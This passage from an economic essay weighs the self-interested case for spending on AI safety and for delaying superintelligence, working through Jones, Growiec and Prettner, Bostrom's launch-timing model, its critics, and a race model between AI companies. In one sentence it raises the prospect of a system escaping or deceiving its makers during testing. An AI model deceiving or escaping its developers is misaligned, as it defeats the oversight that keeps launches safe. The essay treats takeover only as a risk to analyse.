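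In the fuller version, money can remove at most half of the 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would achieve half of that reduction. Jones finds that the selfish optimum is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The optimum falls to 8.3% of GDP if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran ten million simulations with different ones, including initial risks between zero and 2%. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP. The optimum was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, typically those where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it.

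These percentages look too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs an average American about $88,000 in lost consumption and lowers that person's risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000. The discrepancy seems to arise because the March 2025 draft compares the value of remaining life with one year's sacrifice instead of all ten. When all ten years are counted, the first dollar spent buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety under the main assumptions, so a selfish person should spend nothing.

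But those assumptions are also very pessimistic about how much spending can reduce the risk. They imply that $400 billion would lower it by about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what Shulman and Thornley expect from the same amount. If Shulman and Thornley's rate applied to AI, the corrected calculation would justify spending a little over 1% of GDP a year. This is only an illustration, because the spending they consider is mostly on pandemics. Still, the selfish case for a large safety budget depends more on how much risk money can remove than on the value of life. The best opportunities usually get funded first, so the case is much stronger for the first few billion dollars than for the hundreds of billions after them.

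### Giving up most of one's consumption

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) estimates what share of its consumption humanity should give up, every year forever, to remove the risk of extinction from AI. The share is 87.5% if the risk is a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If the risk is a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the share is at least 10%, and about 25% under the paper's central assumptions.

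Giving up 87.5% of consumption would mostly mean giving up future gains, because the calculation assumes that safe AI would make consumption grow by 30% a year. After about seven years, the remaining eighth would be as large as today's total. In the first year, though, an average American would have to live on $7,000.

These answers are also for a benevolent planner who looks after humanity forever, not for one mortal person. With the same assumptions but a forty-year horizon, the value of avoiding the 10% risk falls only to about 79% of consumption. The value of a statistical life implies a lower figure, about 45% of what an average American consumes, because it makes removing a 10% risk worth $1 million, or $25,000 a year for forty years.

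Growiec and Prettner also consider the case where nobody can remove the risk. If extra wealth matters much less to people who are already rich, their planner should build such AI only when the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. That calculation leaves out the possibility that AI would lengthen people's lives, which a selfish person might value more than the wealth.

### Whether a greater danger makes people less willing to prevent it

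Growiec and Prettner (2025) conclude in *The Paradox of Doom* that the greater the threat of extinction, the less reason people have to invest in avoiding it. This seems to undercut all these calculations.

Suppose a woman has a yearly chance *m* of dying of ordinary causes, and humanity has a yearly chance *M* of going extinct. Her chance of being alive in *t* years is (1 − *m*)^*t* × (1 − *M*)^*t*. If she has no other reason to be impatient, she values a future pleasure at that fraction of the same pleasure today, so her discount rate is roughly *m* + *M*. With *m* at 2% and no risk of extinction, a pleasure thirty years away keeps 55% of its value. If *M* is also 2%, it keeps only 30%. The added risk would make her less willing to save for retirement or pay for a sea wall.

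If she is purely selfish, it makes no difference to her whether she dies alone or with everyone else. If she also cares about her descendants, a risk of human extinction matters more to her than an equal risk of dying alone, because they could survive her death from a heart attack but not extinction.

A sea wall does nothing about *M*, but preventing AI takeover would lower it. Her expected remaining life is roughly 1/(*m* + *M*) years, so it is easy to work out what she would gain if a measure halved the risk of extinction. With *m* at 2%:

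| Yearly extinction risk *M* | Expected remaining life | Gain from halving *M* now | Gain from halving *M* in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 years | 6.7 years | 3.6 years |
| 2% | 25 years | 8.3 years | 3.7 years |
| 4% | 17 years | 8.3 years | 2.4 years |
| 8% | 10 years | 6.7 years | 0.8 years |

A measure that takes effect immediately becomes more valuable to her as the danger grows, until *M* reaches about 2.8% a year. Even Hinton's estimate, spread over the century, is about 0.9% a year, so the paradox doesn't hold for prompt measures and realistic risks. Jones likewise finds that doubling the initial risk raises the best level of spending, and the direction of that result doesn't depend on how the model counts the ten years.

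The paradox is stronger when prevention is slow. If the measure takes twenty years to work, doubling *M* from 1% to 2% hardly changes the measure's value to her, and doubling *M* again to 4% lowers that value by a third. The paradox also holds for a measure that removes a fixed amount of risk. Cutting *M* by half a percentage point gives her 6.7 more years if *M* starts at 1%, but only 3.6 if it starts at 2%, because she is then more likely to die of the remaining danger.

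Growiec and Prettner accept an exception for measures that people believe will lower the risk, and mention a pause in dangerous AI development as a possible example. That exception covers most preventive measures. Their argument better explains why people who think nothing will help might stop planning for the future altogether.

### From workplace accidents to the death of everyone

Most American estimates of the value of a statistical life come from the extra pay workers get for risky jobs. The EPA (2024) notes that its policies generally make small changes to relatively small risks, and researchers often ask people about a cut in risk of around 1 in 10,000. The same figure may not apply to a risk that is a hundred times larger and involves everyone dying at once.

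The size of the risk matters because people have limited money, and each further payment hurts more than the one before. Few people could pay $900,000 to remove the risk that Hinton fears, so the figure means only that they should be willing to give up a great deal. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that the same problem arises when society faces several dangers. In one example, two disasters would each halve future consumption, and people would give up 40% of their consumption to prevent one but only 60% to prevent both. If preventing each disaster costs 35%, it is best to prevent just one, even though preventing either seems worthwhile by itself. Similarly, a person who would pay $100,000 to remove the risk from AI, and the same for pandemics and for nuclear war, might not pay $300,000 to remove all three.

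This is a good reason to distrust anyone who multiplies $10 million by a 10% risk and treats the result as a budget. It hardly affects the case for Shulman and Thornley's programme, since $1,200 over ten years is a small part of an average American's income.

Other people's deaths matter only if we count extended self-interest, and in that case the workplace figures are probably too low. A roofer who takes extra pay for dangerous work expects his family to survive him, and perhaps to collect his life insurance. He would presumably want much more for a risk of dying along with his children. Shulman and Thornley note that the EPA and the UK Treasury have recommended higher values for preventing deaths from cancer, because these are more unpleasant than deaths in accidents. They suggest the same for deaths from nuclear winter or an engineered plague.

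Roofers also face a risk that statisticians can count, whereas estimates of the risk from AI are guesses that differ by a factor of thousands. This disagreement doesn't justify using the lowest guess. Someone who is 90% confident in the superforecasters' 0.05% per decade, and gives Hinton's 9% the other 10%, should act on an average of about 0.9%. Her average would be close to zero only if she were nearly certain that the pessimists are wrong.

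### AI against heart disease

A selfish person faces many risks of death and should spend first on those that are cheapest to avoid. Heart disease causes roughly a fifth of American deaths, and the average person has about a 1.3% chance of dying from it per decade. That is more than twice the risk from AI on Ord's figures and about three times the risk on the Metaculus forecast. But heart disease mostly kills people who are already old, while AI would kill people of all ages. The average American would lose about 44 years of life in a global catastrophe, by Shulman and Thornley's population figures.

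For a person spending her own money, heart disease still comes before AI risk. If she buys blood pressure tablets, she gets the whole benefit, but giving the same money to AI safety hardly changes her own risk. Taxes change the comparison because everyone pays together.

American analysts often ask whether a medical treatment costs less than $50,000 per year of healthy life. Shulman and Thornley point out that this limit dates from the 1990s and would now be above $100,000 if it had kept up with prices and incomes. On their most cautious assumptions, their programme costs about $97,000 per year of life, which is just below the updated limit but above the old one. If it lowers the risk by the 0.5 percentage points they think more likely, it costs about $19,000, well below both limits.

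A danger can also deserve some money without being a person's top concern. Shulman and Thornley (2025) put yearly spending on reducing catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million, or about 30 cents per American, while the United States spends trillions of dollars a year on health care. A selfish voter could rank AI well below heart disease and still want the government to spend ten times as much on AI risk as it does now, which would cost her about $3 a year.

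## Whether the hope of a longer life makes the risk worth taking

Premise 3, that prevention is worth more to a person than what they give up for it, could be false even if safety research is cheap, because each year's delay in building superintelligence might delay cures that millions of people need.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that people would often lose more than they gain from a long delay in launching superintelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher, spent much of his career warning that AI could cause human extinction, and he has not withdrawn the warning. But in this paper he counts only people who are alive today, and asks which launch date would give them the longest and best lives. His answer is therefore also the date that would best serve the narrow self-interest of someone with average prospects.

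### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares humanity, deciding whether to build superintelligence, to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. She could die on the table. Without the operation, her risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up, and she can expect to live only a few more months. Some writers compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects that comparison because a player who puts the revolver down is safe, while people who refuse superintelligence will still die, as about 170,000 people do every day.

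He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Without it, he takes the average person to have 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07%, which implies a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

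(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If success would give people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit is 33%.

The 97% figure mostly reflects how large the assumed gain in life expectancy is. Bostrom has explained that he is claiming only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to that level if the assumptions hold, not that such a risk is acceptable. The choice is also artificial, since people who find the risk too high today could launch later, when it is lower.

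### How long to wait

Suppose a launch today would have a chance *p* of killing everyone, and safety research cuts that chance by a proportion *s* each year. A person's yearly chance of dying is *m*₀ before a launch and *m*₁ after a successful one, so a survivor can expect to live another 1/*m*₁ years.

Waiting has three effects on her life expectancy, which are easiest to measure per year of waiting:

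- Research lowers the risk by *sp*, which is worth *sp*/*m*₁ years to her.
- She lives through the year itself, which is worth 1.
- She may die of something else first, with chance *m*₀, and would then lose the (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years that a launch offered her.

Waiting therefore pays as long as

*sp*/*m*₁ + 1 > *m*₀(1 − *p*)/*m*₁.

Multiplying by *m*₁ and collecting the terms in *p* gives

*p* > (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

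She should wait until the risk falls to this threshold, then launch. With *m*₀ = 1/40, *m*₁ = 1/1,400 and *s* = 10%, the threshold is 0.0243/0.125, or about 19%.

If the risk starts at 50%, the first year of research lowers it by about five percentage points, which adds 70 years to her life expectancy. Her 2.5% chance of dying that year reduces it by only 17.5 years, so she waits. After about nine and a half years, the risk has fallen to 19%, and the expected gain and loss from waiting another year are both about 28 years.

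Bostrom reaches the same result in an appendix by writing out expected life as a function of the launch date and finding its maximum. For a starting risk *p*₀, his best launch date is

*t*\* = (1/*s*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)],

which is exactly when *p*₀*e*^(−*st*) has fallen to the threshold. His table gives 9.4 years for this case. The small difference arises because he takes 10% to mean that the risk falls by exactly a tenth over each full year, which corresponds to a continuous rate of 10.5%.

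If she waits nine and a half years, her chance of living to see the launch and surviving it rises from 50% to 64%. The core of the selfish case against a long delay is that she would probably die waiting. The risk takes 39 years to fall to 1%, and if she holds out that long, her chance of reaching the long life is 37%, lower than if she had launched immediately.

A long wait makes sense only if safety research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the threshold rises to 69%, and she should launch at once even when the risk is 50%, because waiting a year would remove only half a percentage point. If the risk falls by 90% a year, she should wait, but for less than two years, because most of the risk will be gone by then.

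In 2021 Binder developed a simpler forerunner of this model, which compared the danger of launching superintelligence with a constant background danger, such as nuclear war, that superintelligence would remove. By Bostrom's account, Binder found that the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting equals the background danger. In the notation above, this happens when the risk falls to *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *s*). If *m*₀ is humanity's yearly chance of extinction from other causes, say 0.1%, and *s* is 10%, humanity should wait until the risk is about 1%. If *m*₀ is one person's 2.5% yearly chance of dying, a selfish person should wait only until the risk is 20%. A selfish person and someone who cares about the species could therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and how fast it is getting safer, but disagree by about 30 years over when to launch it.

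### Too many early deaths

The figure of 2.5% a year is much too high for the near future. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so people with an average of 40 years left do not die at a steady rate of one in forty each year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of the world's population. In his model, 22% of the people now alive die within ten years, compared with about 8% at the actual death rate.

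With *m*₀ at 0.8%, the threshold in the example falls from 19% to about 7%, and the best wait when the risk starts at 50% grows from nine and a half years to about 20. The right figure in each case lies between the two, because the death rate of today's population will rise as it ages.

The correction matters even more when the risk starts at 10%. In Bostrom's model, launching at once is then the best choice, and the average person would lose 16% of their expected life if the launch were delayed ten years. At realistic death rates, they would lose only about 1%. The average living person would therefore lose little from a decade of delay, provided that safety improves by 10% a year. Someone very old or very ill faces a much higher death rate and could still lose a lot.

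### Discounting, better lives and the value of extra years

Bostrom then adds three complications, one at a time. The waits in the table below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and are for a risk that falls by 10% a year. The limits in the second column follow from the same formulas and apply if the only alternative is never to launch. Both the waits and the limits use the death rate of 2.5%.

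| What the person values | Highest risk worth taking | Best wait from a 20% risk | From 50% | From 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of life only | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| With later years discounted by 3% a year | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| And life twice as good after success | 72% | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| And each extra year worth less than the last | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

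Discounting means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years count as 33 and the ordinary 40 count as 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice the ordinary one, so she will risk much less for it. Discounting changes the now-or-never limit much more than the waiting time, which is one reason not to put too much weight on the 97%.

A better life after success, by contrast, favours launching earlier. If that life is good enough, discounting itself starts to favour an earlier launch, because an impatient person wants the better life soon. But some risks are too high for any prize to justify. Even if life after success were infinitely good, a person who discounts by 3% should wait while the risk is above about 35%, because waiting improves her chance of reaching that life.

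Bostrom cites a study that fits badly with the assumption that life would become twice as good. Among hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. He uses the study to show that old people value staying alive. It also implies that most of these patients valued a year in excellent health at most about 9% more than a year in their present condition. Superintelligence might improve their lives in other ways, but better health alone would not make life twice as good for most of them.

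The last complication is that a tenth extra decade may be worth less to a person than the first. Bostrom assumes that the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74, an exponent from research in health economics, so doubling a life makes it 1.67 times as valuable. He observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. The person in his model would refuse it too, but would accept if the chance of death were 40%, which most people probably would not do. (With discounting, what doubles is the discounted lifespan.)

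A man who is more attached to the life he has may want a much longer delay. Suppose he thinks the 1,400-year life would be only twice as good as his ordinary 40 years. With *s* at 10% and no discounting, his threshold is 10%, and from a starting risk of 50% he would wait 16 years. If he thinks it would be only a tenth better, he would wait 33 years. If he valued every year equally but expected AI to give him only 60 years instead of 40, he would wait about 20 years. So Bostrom's short waits require both that AI lengthen life enormously and that people want most of the extra years.

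### Why Bostrom would hurry first and pause later

So far the risk has fallen at a constant rate. Bostrom expects progress to speed up once developers have a system that is ready to launch, because researchers could then test the system itself instead of guessing about it from weaker ones, and could use it to help with the research. The easiest problems would soon run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk falls

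- at 70% a year for about four months,
- at 25% a year for the next year,
- at 5% a year for five more years,
- and at 2% a year after that.

A 20% risk would fall to 14% after four months and to 10.5% after sixteen. Another five years would lower it only to about 8%. The best pause is therefore sixteen months if the risk starts at 20% or 50%. It is under four months if the risk starts at 5%, and more than six years if it starts at 80%.

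The same reasoning makes him want the system sooner. People die while waiting for the system to exist, just as they do during a pause, but safety improves less during that wait. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". For example, if the system is five years away, safety improves by 5% a year until then, and the risk starts at 20%, the best option in the model is to have the system immediately and then pause for sixteen months.

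Tests let researchers launch sooner if the results are good and later if they are bad. Bostrom supposes that nobody knows at first whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five values in between. Researchers run a test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing catastrophe. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, tests in one scenario delay the average launch from 3.9 years to about five and lower the risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they bring the average launch forward from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the risk from 15% to 17%. People are better off on average in both cases, but only if whoever controls the system is willing to respond to a failed test.

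The advice to hurry assumes that the burst of rapid progress will happen and that the danger begins only at the launch. If a system could escape or deceive its makers while they were studying it, part of the risk would come before the pause had done any good, and hurrying to reach that stage would look much less attractive.

Somebody also has to carry out the pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its own lead, since this needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that lead at a few months, less than the sixteen his model often recommends. A longer pause would need an agreement among rivals or action by governments, and he lists many ways these could go wrong. A pause that came too early might discredit later ones. Work might move to military projects or less careful countries, or chips might keep improving so that AI advanced suddenly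 when the pause ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He does allow that the United States and China might suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking compliance.

These dangers are real, but he attaches no numbers to them. They could justify designing a pause carefully as easily as avoiding one.

### What people want besides long lives

In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant objected that people alive today want things a count of life-years leaves out, such as happy children, a world that does not end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that he was not endorsing the narrow standpoint, only working out one part of a more complicated view. He added that most people already live among devices and institutions they cannot explain, and that AI could help them understand the world.

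Bostrom argues that concern for family has roughly offsetting effects on when people would want a launch. A grandmother may accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, but her daughter may want an earlier one to save her. This seems right for people who have already been born, but it doesn't cover the children that a couple aged 25 hope to have in five years. A failed launch before then would deprive the couple of those children, while a delay would not, and Bostrom's model gives the children no weight.

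Even a little concern for such people changes the answer a lot. In the example that starts at 50%, suppose a woman will give up a tenth of her expected life to make humanity safer. She can then wait 20 years instead of nine and a half, which lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 7%. Her chance of reaching the long life falls only from 64% to 57%. Her sacrifice reduces the risk this much because her life expectancy changes little when the launch moves a few years either side of the date that is best for her.

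Another participant compared the standpoint to that of someone who would kill others to save himself. A defender answered that most people do care mainly about themselves and their living relatives, and cited their spending and the worldwide fall in birth rates as evidence. If the defender is right, Bostrom's calculation is a fair guide to how most people will judge a delay, whether or not they should judge it that way.

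### Who agreed to the operation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people care about longevity in the way Bostrom supposes, though he counts Bostrom among the main influences on his views about AI. He imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for a life of 1,000 years, and guesses that they would think the question mad rather than name even 1%.

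He offers no survey, and people might answer differently if reminded that they will otherwise die within decades. Patients often accept a risk of more than 1% in surgery for far fewer extra years. But those patients know their diagnosis, and their surgeons have done the operation before. Nobody has lived to 200, and a person may reasonably discount a promise of 1,400 years from a technology that doesn't exist.

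Häggström's complaint about consent is harder to answer. A patient who chooses surgery risks only her own life, but a launch would risk everyone's, including the lives of those who had refused. Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and he finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom never mentions consent. When a participant raised a similar point, Bostrom answered that a patient makes the final decision and can still use an analysis of the trade-offs, and that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. That is a fair defence of the paper, but if most people would refuse the gamble, the paper cannot show that a launch serves them by their own standards.

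Both critics also worried about how others would use the paper. The participant expected people to quote it as a general endorsement of speed, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. Häggström calls the restriction to living people a deniability clause that lets Bostrom disown the recklessness of his conclusions, and says that the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. Bostrom writes that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself, but he then offers his harbour maxim as a practical upshot, and readers are more likely to remember the maxim than its conditions.

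### Who gets the medicine, and whether it needs superintelligence

The model also gives every survivor the 1,400 years, though a successful launch might leave many people unable to get the treatment. If a person had a one-in-ten chance of getting it and otherwise lived an ordinary life, the 19% threshold would fall only to about 15%. With a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would fall to 5%. Selfish people therefore have good reason to wait if they expect the gains to go to a tiny elite, but not much reason if they merely expect a long queue.

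The model leaves out outcomes worse than death. A launch that ended in lifelong captivity would count as no worse than one that killed people painlessly. Anyone who takes such outcomes seriously should accept less risk than the formulas imply.

Another objection is that the medicine may not require superintelligence. Weaker systems built for biology might find treatments for ageing without being able to take over the world. Bostrom agrees that this would change the answer. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most of them could expect to be alive then. In the worked example, a smaller advance that gave people 80 more years of life instead of 40 would lengthen the best wait from nine and a half years to nearly 16.

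Bostrom thinks death rates are unlikely to fall much before a superintelligence is launched, because new medicines need long clinical trials and then more time to reach billions of people. The same delays would slow medicines that a superintelligence invented, at least at first, yet in his model death rates fall on the day of the launch. He works through what would happen if ordinary medicine improved but never estimates how likely that is. This omission matters because a selfish voter could support both research on ageing and slower development of the most powerful AI, and so get some of the longer life Bostrom promises without taking the risk.

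### Barnett's case against delay

Matthew Barnett, who expects misaligned AIs to trade with people rather than rob them, welcomed the paper and would go further. He argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by slowing medical progress, and that those who favour one rarely take this harm seriously, even though their own parents would be among the dead. He also rejects any moral theory in which people now alive count for almost nothing because so many others could exist in the future.

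One critic replied that a regulator who slows research fails to help the sick but does not harm them, because the disease kills them. Barnett answered that a man who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient, and that a government that forbids research does the same. The distinction may matter for assigning blame, but it makes no difference to a selfish patient, who dies whether the regulator harmed him or only failed to help him.

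Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. He has suggested that people should favour speed for their own sake if they put the risk of extinction below about 15%, and that delay makes sense for those who are confident it is above 50%. With Bostrom's death rate, the formula gives a threshold of 15% if safety improves by about 14% a year. With the actual death rate, the threshold would be about 5%. Barnett's 15% is therefore too high for the average person, unless waiting would make AI safer only slowly.

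### Which delays a selfish person would oppose

A year's delay leaves the average living person roughly as well off if it lowers her risk of death from AI by as much as it raises her chance of dying too soon to benefit. If the risk is 3%, as Metaculus forecasters estimated, the year must lower it by about 0.7 percentage points. A month's delay for outside inspection needs to lower it by only about 0.06 points. It would be odd for a selfish person to oppose inspections that lowered the risk by even slightly more than that, however much she hoped for a cure.

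At least a fifth of the people now alive would die before a thirty-year ban ended. If the risk of launching today is 3%, even a ban that removed all of it would leave them far worse off. But if the risk is 50%, as Hinton fears, and the ban would remove nearly all of it, the average person would gain from the ban. So people with the same selfish aims can disagree about the ban because they disagree about the risk.

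If the danger is low, Bostrom's argument implies that the average person, like the woman with the failing heart, would lose from a takeover and also from a long ban. It still gives no one a selfish reason to welcome a takeover, since a takeover that killed them would also end their hope of a cure.

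## Whose stakes differ: age, health, wealth, country and a share in AI

Premise 4 is that people's stakes are similar enough to unite them. A grandmother and her granddaughter can agree about how dangerous launching superintelligence would be and still prefer launch dates more than a decade apart, because the grandmother will probably die while they wait. People who disagree only about timing can bargain. The premise would be much weaker if some large group stood to gain from an AI takeover itself.

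### Ten years to live, or sixty

Suppose a launch today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone, research lowers that risk by 10% a year, and survivors can expect to live another 1,400 years. By Bostrom's formula, each person should wait until the risk falls to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are her yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch, and *s* is the 10% yearly rate at which research lowers the risk.

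The grandmother has ten years to live, so her *m*₀ is 10% and her threshold is 0.0993/0.2, or just under 50%. She should launch within a month. Her granddaughter has sixty years, which makes her *m*₀ about 1.7% and her threshold about 14%. She should wait 13 years for the risk to fall that far.

Each woman's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it depends on the date:

| Launch | Grandmother | Granddaughter |
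|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 50% |
| In 2 years | 48% | 57% |
| In 5 years | 42% | 64% |
| In 13 years | 24% | 70% |

The date that suits the granddaughter would halve her grandmother's chance. But a two-year delay lowers the grandmother's chance by only two percentage points and raises her granddaughter's by seven, so a short delay need not divide them if the risk is this high. The same delay would divide them more if the risk were low. With a starting risk of 10%, it would cut the grandmother's chance from 90% to 75% and hardly change her granddaughter's.

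These figures are based on a constant chance of dying for each woman, but that chance is low at twenty and rises steeply later. If the granddaughter's death rate stays at 0.07% until she is 30 and then doubles every nine years, which is close to the pattern in rich countries, she should wait about 30 years. If her grandmother's rate is 5% now and doubles just as fast, the grandmother should wait a little under three years. With these more realistic rates, both women should wait longer, but the gap between them also widens.

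Bostrom expects people who are old, sick, poor or miserable to want AI launched earlier than people who are comfortable and secure do. He expects the same of people who discount the future heavily, though his own model supports this only for those who expect a much better life after the launch. None of these people has a reason to want a takeover. A grandmother who would lose ten years of life in a takeover has less to fear from it than her granddaughter, who would lose sixty, but she would gain nothing.

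Love within families brings the two dates closer. If each woman cared as much about the other's prospects as her own, both would choose the same launch date, about four years from now. Bostrom thinks concern for grandchildren and concern for grandparents roughly cancel out on average, but for premise 4 the narrower gap between the dates matters more than whether they do. An old man without younger relatives would still want an early launch.

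### Poor people and poor countries

Bostrom argues that poor people should prefer an earlier launch because their lives have more room to improve and they tend to die sooner. He points out that the average person in a poor country has fewer years left than the average person in a rich country, even though poor countries have younger populations.

Both reasons assume that poor people would share in the gains. Someone with 40 years left who faces the same 50% risk should want the launch delayed by nine and a half years if she is certain to get the new medicine, 12 years if her chance of getting it is one in ten, and 23 years if it is one in a hundred. If she expects to gain nothing, a launch would only put her at risk, so she should never want one. A poor person could be among the most eager for superintelligence or the most opposed to it, depending on how likely she thinks she is to get the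 medicine.

A farmer in a country without an AI industry has particular reason to doubt that she will share in AI's benefits. A failed launch in California would be as likely to kill her as to kill a Californian, but she has no vote in the United States and no claim on the taxes that AI companies pay there. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others, but he does not analyze this difference.

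The farmer and the Californian still have the same interest in preventing a takeover. They differ over how long to wait and who should benefit, and a government that wants a launch could reduce that difference by guaranteeing treatment for people abroad. If a guarantee raised the farmer's chance of treatment from one in a hundred to one in ten, her best launch date would be 11 years earlier. But she would have to believe a guarantee she could not enforce.

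### Workers and savers

A translator who expects AI to take her job might oppose a launch even if she were sure it was safe. Suppose she discounts later years by 3% and expects life after the launch to be half as good as her life now. The 1,400 years she could expect with the launch are then worth about 16 of her present years, while the 40 she could expect without it are worth 18, so she should never want the launch.

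Slower work on superintelligence might not save a translator's job, because much weaker systems can already translate. Replacing her lost income might help her more. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the leading AI company Anthropic, announced a policy framework for job displacement and promised substantial money to support it. The translator and an employer who would profit from replacing her disagree about money and the speed of AI development, but neither would want AI systems to take power from them both.

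People with savings have the opposite reason to care about speed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimated that hopes for AI influence roughly 40% of the stock market, and that a record third of American wealth depends on the same shares. A saver with $300,000, a third of it in such shares, would lose $30,000 if a slowdown cut their price by 30%. At $10 million per statistical life, she should still accept the slowdown if it lowered her risk of death by more than 0.3 percentage points. If she had a tenth as much in AI shares, she should accept it for a reduction of more than 0.03 points.

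Savings therefore give people a reason to oppose a slowdown that does little for safety, but not to welcome a takeover, which would leave them dead or dependent on the AI systems to honour their shares.

The differences so far are about when to launch AI, how to share the gains and who should bear the burden of a delay. The exception is someone like the prisoner in a camp, who might gamble on a takeover.

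### Why the builders should be patient

The people who build AI would die with everyone else if a launch went wrong, but some of them would gain far more than their customers if it went well. Bostrom's model gives little support to the idea that this larger gain explains their haste.

Suppose a year of life after success is worth *k* times as much to a founder as a year now. His lost years in the event of an early death are worth *k* times more, but so is the improvement in his chance of surviving the launch. His threshold is

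(*m*₀ − *m*₁/*k*)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

With 40 years left, a 10% rate of safety progress and no extra prize (*k* = 1), the threshold is 19.4%. It rises to 19.9% if *k* is 10, and even an infinite prize cannot raise it above *m*₀/(*m*₀ + *s*), which is 20%. If the risk starts at 50%, a founder who expects to own half the galaxy should still wait more than nine years and launch only about three and a half months before an ordinary person would, because he has to be alive to enjoy the prize.

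Impatience makes the prize matter more. If the founder and a customer both discount later years by 3%, the founder's threshold is 35% with an unlimited prize, while the customer's is 26% if he expects life to become twice as good. The founder should then want to launch about three years sooner than the customer should, so their interests conflict. But if the risk is 50%, the founder should still wait more than three years.

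Most heads of AI companies are rich, healthy and middle-aged, and by Bostrom's reasoning such people should be more patient than average. He worries that if healthy people always control the decision, each new group of them might delay the launch by another few decades, though he expects competition to prevent this.

### A race between two companies

Competition can make a founder hurry even if he cares only about staying alive. If he expects a rival to launch a system next year that has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and he thinks his own has a 40% chance, then by his estimate launching first cuts his risk of dying by ten percentage points. The rival may also think his own system is the safer one and hurry for the same reason.

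*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this kind of pressure. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins the race. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's level of precautions. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity.

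Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, which are 0.8 and 0.6, and *e* is 0.5. If the leader chooses precautions of 0.5, its score is 0.3. The follower can beat that score with precautions just under 0.3, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would give it 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the follower races.

If the leader cuts its precautions to 0.4, the follower can win only by cutting its own below 0.2, and winning that way is worth less than 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2, so the follower no longer gains by overtaking. The leader therefore settles at 0.4, and the world has a 60% chance of disaster. The leader's precautions equal its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Halving the lead to 0.1 would raise the chance of disaster to 80%. With the original lead of 0.2, lowering *e* to 0.2 would let the leader take every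 precaution.

Both teams would be better off if the leader took every precaution and the follower let it win. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.4, and the follower 0.5 instead of 0.2. But the follower could then do better than 0.5 by winning with precautions just under 0.8, so the leader has little reason to rely on a promise to hold back unless someone can enforce it.

Extra teams can also add to the danger. More surprisingly, *Racing to the precipice* finds that the danger grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities. That is a problem for proposals to make AI companies more open, but openness about precautions could help companies keep a promise to take them.

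The builders' stakes differ most from other people's in enmity, *e*. A nurse has almost nothing to lose if one company's safe AI beats another's, so her *e* is close to zero and she should want the leader to take every precaution. A founder may lose a fortune and a place in history if a rival wins, or may believe that the rival would use the technology badly. He will therefore accept more risk of an AI takeover to avoid coming second, even though he opposes a takeover as much as the nurse does.

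### Capped losses and optimistic founders

Shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, and a bankrupt company cannot pay for the rest of the damage. If a company worth $1 trillion launches a system with a 1% chance of killing a million people, the expected harm is $100 billion, at $10 million per life. The shareholders' expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. If the launch would earn $50 billion, they gain from going ahead, even though the expected harm is twice the profit.

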